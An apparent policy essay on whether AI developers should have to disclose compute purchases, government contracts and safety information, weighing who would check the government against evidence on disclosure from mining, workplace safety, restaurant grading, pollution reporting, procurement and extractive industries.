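Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction, which tends to go with greater ability. Developers could compare perplexities without revealing what they had spent or how they had trained their models.

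Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected limits on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results on tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became far more capable.

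The choice of test text is also a problem. OpenAI had already published a record of how well its models predict text, but it measured this on its own code, which outsiders cannot use to test other models. Outsiders could use a public test text, but developers could train on it. A perplexity figure also describes only the model, so it would help decide which developers should report on their safeguards but cannot replace those reports.

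### When the government is also the customer

The main objection to confidential reporting is that the government buys from the companies it would oversee. This objection is very strong for military contracts. The Pentagon already has the text of every agreement it signs, so it would learn nothing new if developers reported that text. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon proposed the clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". Officials who wanted that clause had no reason to punish a developer for accepting it.

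The same officials may also design the reporting system. In October 2026 President Trump set up a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, leads its committee on reporting and response. His role includes creating ways for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Two of the bills in Congress would send developers' information to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. Warner's bill would limit the NSA to giving advice, but the American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

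The objection is weaker for security incidents, because a customer wants to know if its supplier's product is defective or stolen. The government can also be a victim. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, since developers' current commitments to the administration are voluntary. The objection is also weaker for compute, where officials have less to hide, although a government that wants its country's developers to stay ahead may not mind how they do it.

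Confidentiality can also hide what the government does with its power. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, examines the administration's system for reviewing models before release, which the White House has said it will keep secret. While officials were developing the system, they used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days. De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds and deadlines while keeping the test methods classified, as export rules long did by stating which encryption key lengths needed a licence. Developers and the public would then know when a review was due, but they still wouldn't know what the government had asked for in a contract.

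Confidentiality also would not protect a developer that strictly limits military use from losing the Pentagon's business, as Anthropic did. The August blueprint's rule against penalising truthful disclosures would not help much, because it would bind the regulator and the Pentagon could still buy from someone else.

### Who could check the government

Congress is the most obvious body to check these contracts, since FOIA doesn't authorize agencies to withhold records from it. A committee can demand an unredacted contract and issue a subpoena if the Pentagon refuses. Committees are likely to try this more often in 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, government technology and the industry's ties to the White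 House. But this check depends on elections, and the president's party controlled both houses when the Pentagon signed its first agreements with the four developers. Members who read classified terms also can't tell the public what they found.

Congress can also make the Pentagon keep better records. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, introduced in June 2026, would require records of how the military made decisions and chose targets when it used AI-enabled weapons, for later review. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* says the bill would also protect staff who report misuse, with confidential and anonymous reporting channels.

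Auditors depend less on which party is in power. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, not the president. By law, a prototype agreement that pays more than $5 million must normally let its head examine the company's records. But the law exempts companies that had no other agreement giving the government audit rights in the previous year, which may include AI companies new to government work. A senior contracting official can also waive the requirement. The Pentagon's inspector general, by contrast, works inside the department, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the person in that post.

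An agency that buys little AI could receive the reports instead. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* describes a House bill that would put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of model disclosures, including details of training compute. The FTC is formally independent, but President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and its chairman sits on Clayton's task force. Anthropic's draft bill would send incident reports to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts notes that only Commerce could then seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. This would keep the decision away from the military, though the commerce and defence secretaries both answer to the president.

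The agency receiving the reports would need staff who can understand them. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes examiners modeled on the Federal Reserve staff who continuously supervise the largest American banks. It would rotate the examiners and restrict moves between examiner and developer jobs. These rules would guard against examiners growing too close to a developer but would offer less protection against pressure from elsewhere in the government.

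Regulators outside the federal government are the most independent of the Pentagon. Under SB 53, California already receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, and the European Commission can demand compute figures from American developers that sell in Europe. Neither routinely receives copies of Pentagon contracts, and the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems made exclusively for military use.

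## The case against: what disclosure costs firms and competition

In 2024, trade associations objected to parts of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which would have required firms to report compute figures quarterly, even though the bureau would have kept the reports secret. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked the bureau to state explicitly that nobody could obtain the reports through FOIA. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) made the same request and called the information "highly sensitive". None of the groups opposed reporting outright, but firms that worry about a leak from a regulator would presumably object much more strongly to publication.

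A 2023 revision of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data-centre operators to report figures such as energy and water use. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, report that Microsoft and the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article making every site's figures confidential. The European Commission adopted the article almost word for word, though it says confidentiality was always part of its plan. DIGITALEUROPE (2024) called the performance figures commercially sensitive and asked the authorities to erase reported data within two years.

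According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, Commission officials feared that operators would stop reporting if each site's figures became public. But even with those figures kept secret, only 36 percent of eligible data centres had reported by April 2026.

### Why an honest firm might stay silent

In Verrecchia's 1983 model, a firm with nothing to hide may still keep quiet, because it publishes only when its true value, minus the proprietary cost, is higher than the average value of the silent firms. In the earlier example, with a disclosure cost of 20 points, every developer below 40 stayed silent and customers valued each of them at 20. A mandate would make all of these developers worse off. A developer at 39 would end up with 19 (39 − 20), one point less than before, and a developer at 2 would fall from 20 to −18. Their average loss would be 20 points, equal to the proprietary cost, because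 the more careful developers' gains in reputation would offset the less careful ones' losses.

Firms in this model cannot improve, so the mandate has no deterrent effect. Supporters expect it to make developers more careful, and it is worthwhile only if that improvement and customers' better choices together outweigh the cost.

### What rivals and suppliers could learn

The working paper *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019, revised 2025) describes three ways published accounts can hurt a firm. Rivals can see which markets are profitable and enter them, they can copy the firm's innovations, and customers and suppliers can bargain harder. The paper also cites a survey of private European firms in which 61 percent worried about competitors reading their accounts and 48 percent said they had downloaded a competitor's.

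Disclosing compute purchases would probably hurt developers most by weakening their position in negotiations with suppliers. Suppose a supplier sells $10 billion of capacity to each of three developers. A secret 10 percent discount for one of them costs the supplier $1 billion. If the other two can see the discount and demand the same, it costs $3 billion, so the supplier may refuse. A developer's published commitments would also show suppliers when its contracts expire and whether it is about to run short of capacity. Anthropic has already paid extra for capacity when it ran short, and a supplier that saw such a shortage coming could hold out for more.

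Disclosing purchase dates would give rivals some information about a developer's plans. A cluster's computing power sets a minimum time for a training run of a given size, so a rival that also knew the cluster's delivery date could estimate the earliest date the developer could finish that run. The estimate would be rough, because clusters run below their theoretical maximum and the developer might use the chips to serve customers instead.

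Disclosing how a firm allocates its compute may reveal the most to rivals. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates the sensitivity of compute-use data as high, because the data show both a company's relative resources and how productive its research is. In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing how much compute they used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Even a simple cost breakdown can help rivals. Wan and colleagues calculate that Writer spent nothing on data for its model, while data made up about 40 percent of IBM's spending. A competitor could infer that Writer had found a way to avoid paying for data. The public would need the same kind of breakdown to judge how much a developer spends on safety, so the figures most useful to the public are also among the most useful to rivals.

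Some rivals already have part of this information. Google and SpaceX both sell compute to Anthropic while competing with it, and each knows the price, size and timing of its own deal. They would learn less from publication than OpenAI or Meta would, and would lose some of the advantage they have as suppliers.

Government contracts raise a similar concern about imitation. *Disclosure or Marketing* (2026), a study of forms in which vendors describe their AI systems to American public agencies, reports that vendors feared competitors could use public documents to work out how their systems were built. Many, including vendors who supported disclosure in principle, filled in the forms with general descriptions or sales language. If contracts had to be published, the parties could similarly write sensitive terms more vaguely or move them into side documents.

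### Security

A public list of data centres and their computing power would help a spy or saboteur choose targets. Detailed figures on a site's cooling and power supply could help an attacker find weak points. A shared building may house systems for hospitals, banks or government offices as well as an AI developer. Confidential reports carry some of this risk too. SIIA (2024), the software industry's trade association, pointed to recent breaches of government-held information and objected to sending reports about AI models by email.

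Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency can reveal vulnerabilities, but note that experience in computer security counts against relying on obscurity. That experience mostly concerns software flaws, which a company can fix once someone reports them, whereas it cannot move a data centre after publishing the address. However, a building that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide, and local residents and planning officials usually know where it is.

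Some companies publish site figures anyway. Meta discloses water and electricity use at its data centre in DeKalb, Illinois, although its lobby group in Brussels wanted such figures kept secret. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told reporters that the industry should do "a much better job of getting the facts out" (NPR Illinois, *Lessons from 3 communities*, 2026).

The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in October 2026, would make the Energy Information Administration publish who owns each data centre and how much power and water it uses. Companies could face fines of up to $1 million a day for withholding information or misleading the agency (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*).

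The security objection is strongest against publishing each site's address, power supply and chips together. It is much weaker against publishing a developer's total spending or the value of its contracts with each supplier, because those figures don't identify a site to attack. A mandate could require developers to publish those figures and report the details of each site only to a regulator.

### The burden on smaller firms

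The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that complying with its 2024 rule would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. CCIA said this "vastly underestimates" the work and asked that reports be due once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said a company would have to coordinate the teams that run its computing infrastructure, build and test its models, forecast customers' needs and give legal advice. But even ten times the official estimate would be about 3,300 hours per company, roughly the work of two full-time employees, which is trivial for a company like Anthropic that spends billions of dollars on compute every quarter.

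The burden would be heavier for small companies. SIIA worried about start-ups, including those serving national security agencies. Omaar (2024) warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects. Few small companies could afford to train a model above the bureau's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A mandate covering every AI company with a government contract would reach many more of them, and they would have fewer lawyers than large companies to handle it.

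### Evidence from European company accounts

Publishing a report may cost a firm more than preparing it. In the European Union, limited companies must prepare full accounts whatever their size, but each country can let smaller private ones publish only a short version. For much of the period that Breuer and colleagues studied, the exemption limits were at most about €4 million in assets, €8 million in sales and 50 employees, and some countries set them lower. A company above the limits generally must publish its income statement and a management report that discusses strategy and research.

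Breuer and colleagues used these differences to estimate how publication affected innovation in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. Innovative firms tend to grow and cross the limits, so simply comparing firms above and below them would have been misleading. Instead, the researchers built one Europe-wide distribution of firm sizes for each industry, applied each country's limits to it, and calculated the share of firms that would have to report fully. A limit of 50 employees, for example, exempts fewer firms in an industry that needs many workers. The researchers then tested whether innovation was lower where a country's limits caught more of an industry's firms. This difference-in-differences design compared places rather than periods before and after a change in the law, and it controlled for anything that affected a whole country or a whole industry in a given year.

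Where the share of firms that had to report was 10 percentage points higher, the share of innovating firms was 1.8 points lower, or about 5 percent of the 38 percent average. The average firm's spending on innovation was 16 percent lower. Total spending in the industry did not fall, because a few firms, mostly large ones, spent more. Innovations that firms developed themselves declined, while imitations did not. Firms also innovated more when their suppliers, customers and competitors had to report, which suggests that they learned from what others published.

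A second test comes from a German reform. Before 2007, only 5 to 10 percent of limited companies obeyed the rule to publish their accounts, and more than 90 percent did after Germany began to enforce it. Innovation spending fell most in local markets where limited companies were common, and the decline was concentrated in markets with few firms. Profit margins fell too, as they would if rivals or customers were using the accounts. The reform came just before the financial crisis, but Breuer and colleagues report that tighter credit does not explain the result.

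These findings are good evidence that proprietary costs exist, but the firms were very different from AI developers. The largest European companies always had to publish full accounts, so the study mainly measures what happened when smaller ones had to do so too. The firms harmed were typically small, with a profitable niche that bigger competitors hadn't noticed. The market for AI models is already well known, and a new entrant needs billions of dollars to compete in it. A mandate limited to the largest developers would also put the costs on them and let smaller firms learn from their disclosures, which might reverse the shift towards large firms.

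A firm is worst off when it has to publish its contracts and compute purchases and its rivals don't, because it gives information away and learns nothing in return. An American mandate that covered OpenAI and Anthropic would probably leave Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba free to read the American companies' figures without publishing their own.

Less innovation is also not always a loss. When firms can copy each other's successful experiments, they may experiment too little, but when they can't learn from each other, they may persist with methods that don't work. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation*, Lucas Mahieux of Tilburg University describes a model of two firms facing this tradeoff. Mandatory disclosure leads to better investment than no disclosure if managers care only about long-term cash flow, but it can lead to worse investment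 if they care enough about the current share price, because they avoid risky new methods whose early failures would become public. AI developers that raise money every few months may care that much about their current share price.

### Evidence from Danish concrete

The best-known warning about publishing prices comes from Denmark. In October 1993 the Danish Competition Council decided to publish ready-mixed concrete prices because builders usually negotiated secret discounts and the council thought better-informed buyers would push prices down. It collected invoices for two standard grades from 18 production sites in three regions. Roughly every quarter, with a delay of about three months, it published each site's list price, its average invoice price and the average of its five lowest prices, but not individual contracts.

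Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, found that average prices for the two grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while inflation was 1 to 2 percent. The council's figures show a 19 percent rise between January and October 1994. Around the city of Aarhus, most of the increase came between April and July, just after the first figures appeared. Prices there had varied by up to 30 percent around the average, but the variation shrank to 2 to 4 percent as the biggest discounts disappeared.

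Secret discounts can keep a market with few sellers competitive. Each seller is tempted to undercut the others to win an order, and the others can't be sure who did it. Once prices are public, a seller knows that its rivals will see a discount and match it, so it has less reason to offer one, even if the sellers never meet or agree on anything.

Albaek and colleagues could not measure what would have happened without publication, because the council refused to share its earlier data and comparable prices from other regions were not available. Construction was also recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20 percent in 1994. They answer that production was still below its 1991 level, that the industry had plenty of spare capacity, and that the price of cement, the main ingredient, fell. The timing and the convergence of prices support their explanation, but 19 percent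 is probably too precise an estimate of the effect of publication. The council concluded that list and actual prices had come closer only because actual prices rose, and it formally ended publication in December 1996.

Albaek and colleagues also cite research concluding that American rail freight rates for grain rose after Congress required disclosure of contract terms. That case is closer to a mandate for AI developers because the law covered negotiated contracts.

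Compute has some of the features that made concrete vulnerable to silent coordination on prices. A few companies supply most AI chips and large cloud contracts, they deal with the same customers repeatedly, and they negotiate prices privately. But concrete of a given grade is the same everywhere, while a compute contract combines particular chips with power, delivery dates and exit rights, so suppliers would find it harder to tell whether one had undercut another. Compute orders are also much larger and rarer. Undercutting rivals to win a $100 billion contract might be worthwhile even if they then cut their own prices, which makes coordination harder to sustain. The buyers are also powerful enough to support new suppliers.

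The form of disclosure probably matters more than these differences. Anthropic's filing gives a minimum total for its Google contract, which doesn't reveal a price per chip unless the reader also knows how many chips Anthropic will get. Quarterly unit prices for named types of chip would be much closer to what the Danish council published. The council's three-month delay did not prevent the price rise, so a similar delay would not make it safe to require firms to disclose unit prices.

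### What the stock-market filings have already exposed

Supporters of a mandate can reply that investors, rivals and suppliers already know much of this about Anthropic from its own filing and SpaceX's.

Anthropic's purchases since SpaceX published the price of their deal in May 2026 are a limited test of the harm from disclosure. Anthropic went on to sign many more contracts, and the monthly cost of the SpaceX deal more than doubled, so publishing the price clearly did not stop it from buying compute. But these figures don't show whether it paid more than it would have otherwise, because totals without quantities don't give a unit price and demand was rising at the same time. Anthropic's own filing is also too recent to have had much effect on prices, since its largest contracts already fix minimum payments for years. If suppliers use the filing against Anthropic, the effect will appear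 when it negotiates new contracts. SpaceX and Anthropic also chose to sell shares to the public and could expect the money raised to outweigh the harm from disclosure, which a developer under a mandate might not.

The filings weaken the argument for not requiring the remaining developers to disclose. OpenAI can now read Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft before negotiating its own, while Anthropic cannot read OpenAI's. Breuer and colleagues' reasoning about spillovers implies that a mandate covering both companies would do Anthropic little further harm and would let it learn about OpenAI's contracts.

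## Does publicity make organisations behave better? Evidence from other industries

A disclosure mandate justifies the burden on developers only if it changes how they behave. Nobody has tested whether publicity has this effect on AI developers, but governments have made mines, factories, restaurants, oil companies and their own purchasing offices publish comparable information, and economists have measured what happened afterwards.

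Two problems make the results hard to interpret. Lawmakers often pass disclosure rules after a disaster, when firms might have improved anyway, so a good study needs a comparison group of firms that the rule did not cover. Also, when firms supply the published figures, an apparent improvement may only be a change in how they report.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, then added a mine-safety section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. The section requires mine owners that report to the SEC to list serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. American owners must also file an 8-K when an inspector issues an imminent danger order, which is more serious than an ordinary citation. Owners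 must report all this even if it is too minor to matter to investors.

Almost none of the information was new. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American mines, had put its findings online since 2000, usually within a day of the inspection. But its website listed them mine by mine, often under the name of a subsidiary, and outsiders could not easily find out which mines a listed company owned. The new rule required each company to add up its own record and publish it where investors already looked.

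Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, used a difference-in-differences design to compare mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not. The detailed figures are in their 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, which covers 2,726 mines under the disclosure rule and 23,533 others between 2002 and 2013. At mines under the rule, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 percent relative to the other mines. Injuries that killed miners, permanently disabled them or kept them off work for at least a week fell by 13 percent on the same comparison, or about 0.2 a year for every 100 full-time workers. Mine operators report injuries themselves, so the researchers left out minor ones, which are easier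 to hide.

Improving safety lowered coal output per hour worked by 7.1 percent relative to mines the rule didn't cover. Only coal mines had reliable output data. If wages take about an eighth of a coal mine's revenue, as the researchers assumed, the extra labour cost is about 0.9 percent of revenue.

They also tested other explanations. If inspectors had gone easier on listed companies by writing minor citations instead of severe ones, which would have kept the violations out of the accounts, minor citations should have risen, but they fell as well. Listed companies might have been more sensitive to public anger after the explosion, but both groups had responded alike after the Sago mine disaster of 2006, when Congress tightened the rules for all mines. Nor did listed companies start selling their most dangerous mines to private owners more often. The result still comes from one law, one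 starting date and one industry, but it is hard to explain without disclosure.

Investors seem to have been part of the reason. Before the rule, share prices did not react when the agency posted an imminent danger order on its website. Afterwards, when the company also had to file an 8-K, its shares fell by an average of 0.7 percent over five days. Shares fell about 2 percent over two days after a company's first such filing, and about half a percent after later ones. Mutual funds also sold shares, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment. These estimates are less precise than those for injuries, and only 37 of the 151 companies filed any such 8-K, so share prices probably explain only part of the improvement. Executives also had to certify the safety record every quarter along with the accounts, which may have drawn their attention to it.

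### Press releases about workplace violations

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces safety rules in most other American workplaces, inspects fewer than 1 percent of them in a year. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. OSHA did not announce the policy, so managers could learn about it only by seeing a release about another employer.

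In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the threshold to measure the effect on other firms. A site fined $41,000 was probably no more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but it was more likely to appear in the local paper. Johnson looked at later inspection results at other sites in the same sector within 5 kilometres, and compared those near a site fined just above the threshold with those near a site fined just below it.

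In a draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) found that neighbours of sites above the threshold had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of sites below it, which averaged 2.36. Because the regional offices did not follow the policy strictly, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The effect of an actual release is therefore 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a fall of 73 percent.

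Several checks support the result. Sites in other sectors did not improve, even when they were nearby. Johnson found no effect at the arbitrary thresholds he picked for comparison. The result also held when he counted only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, so it can't be explained by publicity merely changing which sites inspectors visited.

The estimate for accidents is less reliable. Inspections after a death or other very serious accident were 47 percent less common near sites above the threshold. But crossing the threshold produced an extra press release only about a quarter of the time. Dividing 47 percent by that share would imply that a release prevents more than 100 percent of these accidents, so the true effect is probably a good deal smaller.

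The study's best-known claim is that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. That figure depends heavily on how far from the publicised site one counts. Johnson's 2017 draft counted only inspected sites within 5 kilometres and estimated at least 40. The published version counts sites farther away, and Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) reports that Johnson started from about 311 inspections of similar sites within 31 miles (50 kilometres) and acknowledged making some assumptions.

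Workers' bargaining power mattered more than anything else Johnson examined. Firms improved after a nearby press release only where unions were strong, whether or not their own staff belonged to one. Slides for a talk by Johnson (2022) add that the effect was larger in areas with robust local newspapers. Customers can also punish firms. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after an OSHA release about it, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. The former head of OSHA also said that company lawyers had told him their clients feared the press release more than the fine. In the deterrence condition, publicity raised *L*, the loss from exposure, well above the official penalty.

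Publicity also brought the regulator more information. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) found that whistleblower tips rose by about 15 percent at nearby sites in the same industry after a press release. The increase was larger where employees had stronger legal protection and where the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme. The tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries. Johnson found fewer violations per inspection, but both results can be true if most firms improved while tips sent inspectors to those that had not.

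### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are the best-known success of mandatory disclosure, and Fung, Graham and Weil used them as the model for targeted transparency. The main evidence is a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, who found that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent after the county introduced grades in January 1998. Customers began to favour clean restaurants, and an A grade raised revenue by about 5 percent. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

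Only the hospital finding showed a benefit to health, and it has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. In the mid-1990s, one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit southern California, probably because of contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Cases were already falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced its grades. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to southern counties that did not change their grading rules, they found the same apparent effect there.

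Jin and Leslie (2019), replying to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, defend their result for Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but concede that it is not statistically significant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles grades may also have improved conditions in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but it would require the grades to have helped Orange County at least as much as Los Angeles, and the egg outbreak is a simpler explanation.

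Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, and their results do not rule out an effect of grades on health. In their working paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader explain that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so even a careful study could miss a substantial improvement. Still, the 20 percent figure strongly influenced policy. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted grades after 2003, and officials or commentators cited the figure in 61 percent of the adoption debates the researchers found.

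Scores can also rise without cleaner kitchens, because inspectors know that a low grade will hurt a restaurant's business. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group, notes evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and of inconsistent scoring in New York. There is better evidence that customers respond to scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a paper on a San Francisco project that put hygiene scores on the review site Yelp, found that purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to others, and by a further 9 percent when Yelp showed a prominent warning. Restaurants with a warning were also less likely to earn a second one.

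### Toxic emissions, or reports of them

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress required factories to report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law set no limit on the releases, yet the reported total fell by nearly half between 1988 and the late 1990s.

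James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the EPA first released the data. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

Both the original decline and Konar and Cohen's result rely on factories' own reports, which are mostly estimates rather than measurements. A factory that changes its estimating method can report less pollution without emitting less. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with data from EPA air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the monitor readings. Reports for lead and nitric acid looked particularly doubtful.

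Factories can also disappear from the data, because they have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Lori Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

There was no good comparison group either, because the rule covered factories across the country at once. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, while the reported figures were falling. Some of the improvement was probably real, since investors and neighbours had reasons to press for it, but nobody knows how much.

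### What happened when governments opened their purchasing records

European Union law has long required public bodies to publish notices of large contracts in an official register. In July 2015 the EU released the register's history as a bulk download that people could search and analyse. As in the mining case, this made already public information easier to use. *The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement* (Duguay, Rauter and Samuels, 2023) compares contracts above the size threshold for the register with those just outside its scope, before and after the change.

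Officials became more likely to award the larger contracts through open bidding. The effect varied with scrutiny from campaign groups and investigative journalists, and with how much national regulators could learn from the data. But the same contracts became more likely to need costly changes after signing. Duguay and colleagues think this is because open bidding stopped officials from using what they privately knew about which suppliers were reliable.

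*Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes*, a procurement law specialist's review of the study's 2019 working paper, reports that officials became 8.7 percentage points more likely to choose a new supplier and that contract values fell by about 8 percent. Officials also became 38 percent more likely to judge bids on price alone, and contract changes rose by 2.9 points. Performance suffered most in complex projects and with new suppliers. The reviewer warns that public bodies fill in the register themselves, with many gaps and errors. Prices fell here but rose for Danish concrete, probably because publication brought in new bidders instead of helping a few established sellers watch each other.

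Publishing more data had less effect in three countries studied in *Measuring the benefits of open contracting* (Adam, Fazekas and Tóth, 2020). Paraguay opened a new procurement website in 2015, and Mexico began releasing its data in a standard international format in 2017. Slovakia went further in 2011 by requiring public bodies to put the contracts themselves online. The paper matches contracts by features such as value and sector, and compares those from the year before each reform with those from the year after, except in Mexico, where it had only three months of data on either side.

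In Mexico, the share of contracts with a single bidder, a common warning sign of corruption, rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, although the average number of bids also rose. In Paraguay, the share of repeat winners rose by 5 percent. Reformers had hoped both shares would fall, but about a fifth of the Mexican contracts had no record of how many bids they received, and buyers in Paraguay did not have to record every bid.

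Slovakia's results look better. Among the most comparable contracts, the share with a single bidder fell by 19 percentage points and each contract attracted two more bids on average. In a broader sample, the number of bids rose by one and the single-bidder share did not change significantly. Slovakia also changed other purchasing rules soon afterwards, and none of the three studies had a comparison group of contracts that the reform did not cover. Adam and colleagues found no consistent short-term effect in any of the countries. Organisations that promote open contracting helped pay for the research, which makes this conclusion more credible.

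The Open Contracting Partnership, one of those organisations, gives a more encouraging account of Slovakia. Campaigners there used the published contracts to expose the purchase of hospital scanners at double the normal price from a shell company linked to a senior politician. Almost 8 percent of the public looks at a contract or receipt online each year. Both accounts may be right, because a few readers can uncover a scandal without changing the average number of bids, and one year is a short time for journalists to find stories and for officials to start fearing exposure.

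### What happened when oil and mining companies published their payments

Disclosure rules for oil and mining companies are the nearest precedent for publishing sums of money. Oil, gas and mining companies pay governments for the right to extract resources, and campaigners have long suspected them of paying too little, sometimes by bribing officials. Between 2014 and 2017, European countries and Canada began to require these companies to publish their payments to every government each year, broken down by project and type of payment.

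Rauter (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures*, compared companies under these rules with companies from elsewhere that extracted the same type of resource in the same country in the same year. He measured payments using accounts from thirteen host countries that reconciled what companies said they paid with what the government said it received, so he did not have to rely on the companies' new reports. These accounts were published both before and after the rules changed. Payments by the disclosing companies rose by about 12 percent relative to the others.

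The companies' capital spending in host countries also fell by 28 percent relative to competitors outside the rules, which increased theirs. In African auctions for oil and gas licences, disclosing companies bid and won less often. When a licence passed to a company that did not have to disclose, output per well fell by about 3.5 percentage points compared with licences that passed to disclosing companies. A host country could therefore collect more from existing projects and get less from new ones. Rauter attributes this to the rules covering only some companies, rather than to disclosure itself.

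The price of oil collapsed in 2014, just as the first rules took effect, and may have hurt some companies more than others. Rauter controlled for shocks common to each resource. For investment, he also compared companies from the same country that came under the rules at different times because their financial years ended in different months, and investment still fell. The two groups had also followed similar trends before the rules.

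Companies reacted more strongly if campaigners had already targeted them or the press covered them heavily. To help people use the reports, the campaign group Global Witness wrote a handbook on finding suspicious payments in them and ran training events for journalists and activists.

### The cases compared

| Case | What became public | Who could act on it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety, United States, 2010 | Violations and deaths, already public elsewhere | Investors, executives | Citations down 11%, serious injuries down 13%, coal output per hour down 7% |
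| Workplace press releases, United States, 2009 | Violations and fines at the worst sites | Workers and unions, customers | 73% fewer violations at similar sites within 5 km |
| Restaurant grades, Los Angeles, 1998 | An inspector's verdict, as a letter | Diners | Higher scores, and revenue that followed the grades; no reliable evidence of less illness |
| Toxic Release Inventory, United States, from 1987 | An outcome: emissions, as estimated by factories | Investors, neighbours, campaigners | Reported emissions down by nearly half; real fall unknown |
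| EU procurement data, 2015 | Contract values and award methods, already public elsewhere | Journalists, campaigners, regulators, rival bidders | More open bidding, but more costly changes after signing |
| Procurement data, Mexico and Paraguay | Contract values and bidding data | Bidders, journalists, officials | No consistent change |
| Contract publication, Slovakia, 2011 | Contract text | Journalists, campaigners, citizens | More bids, though other reforms came at the same time |
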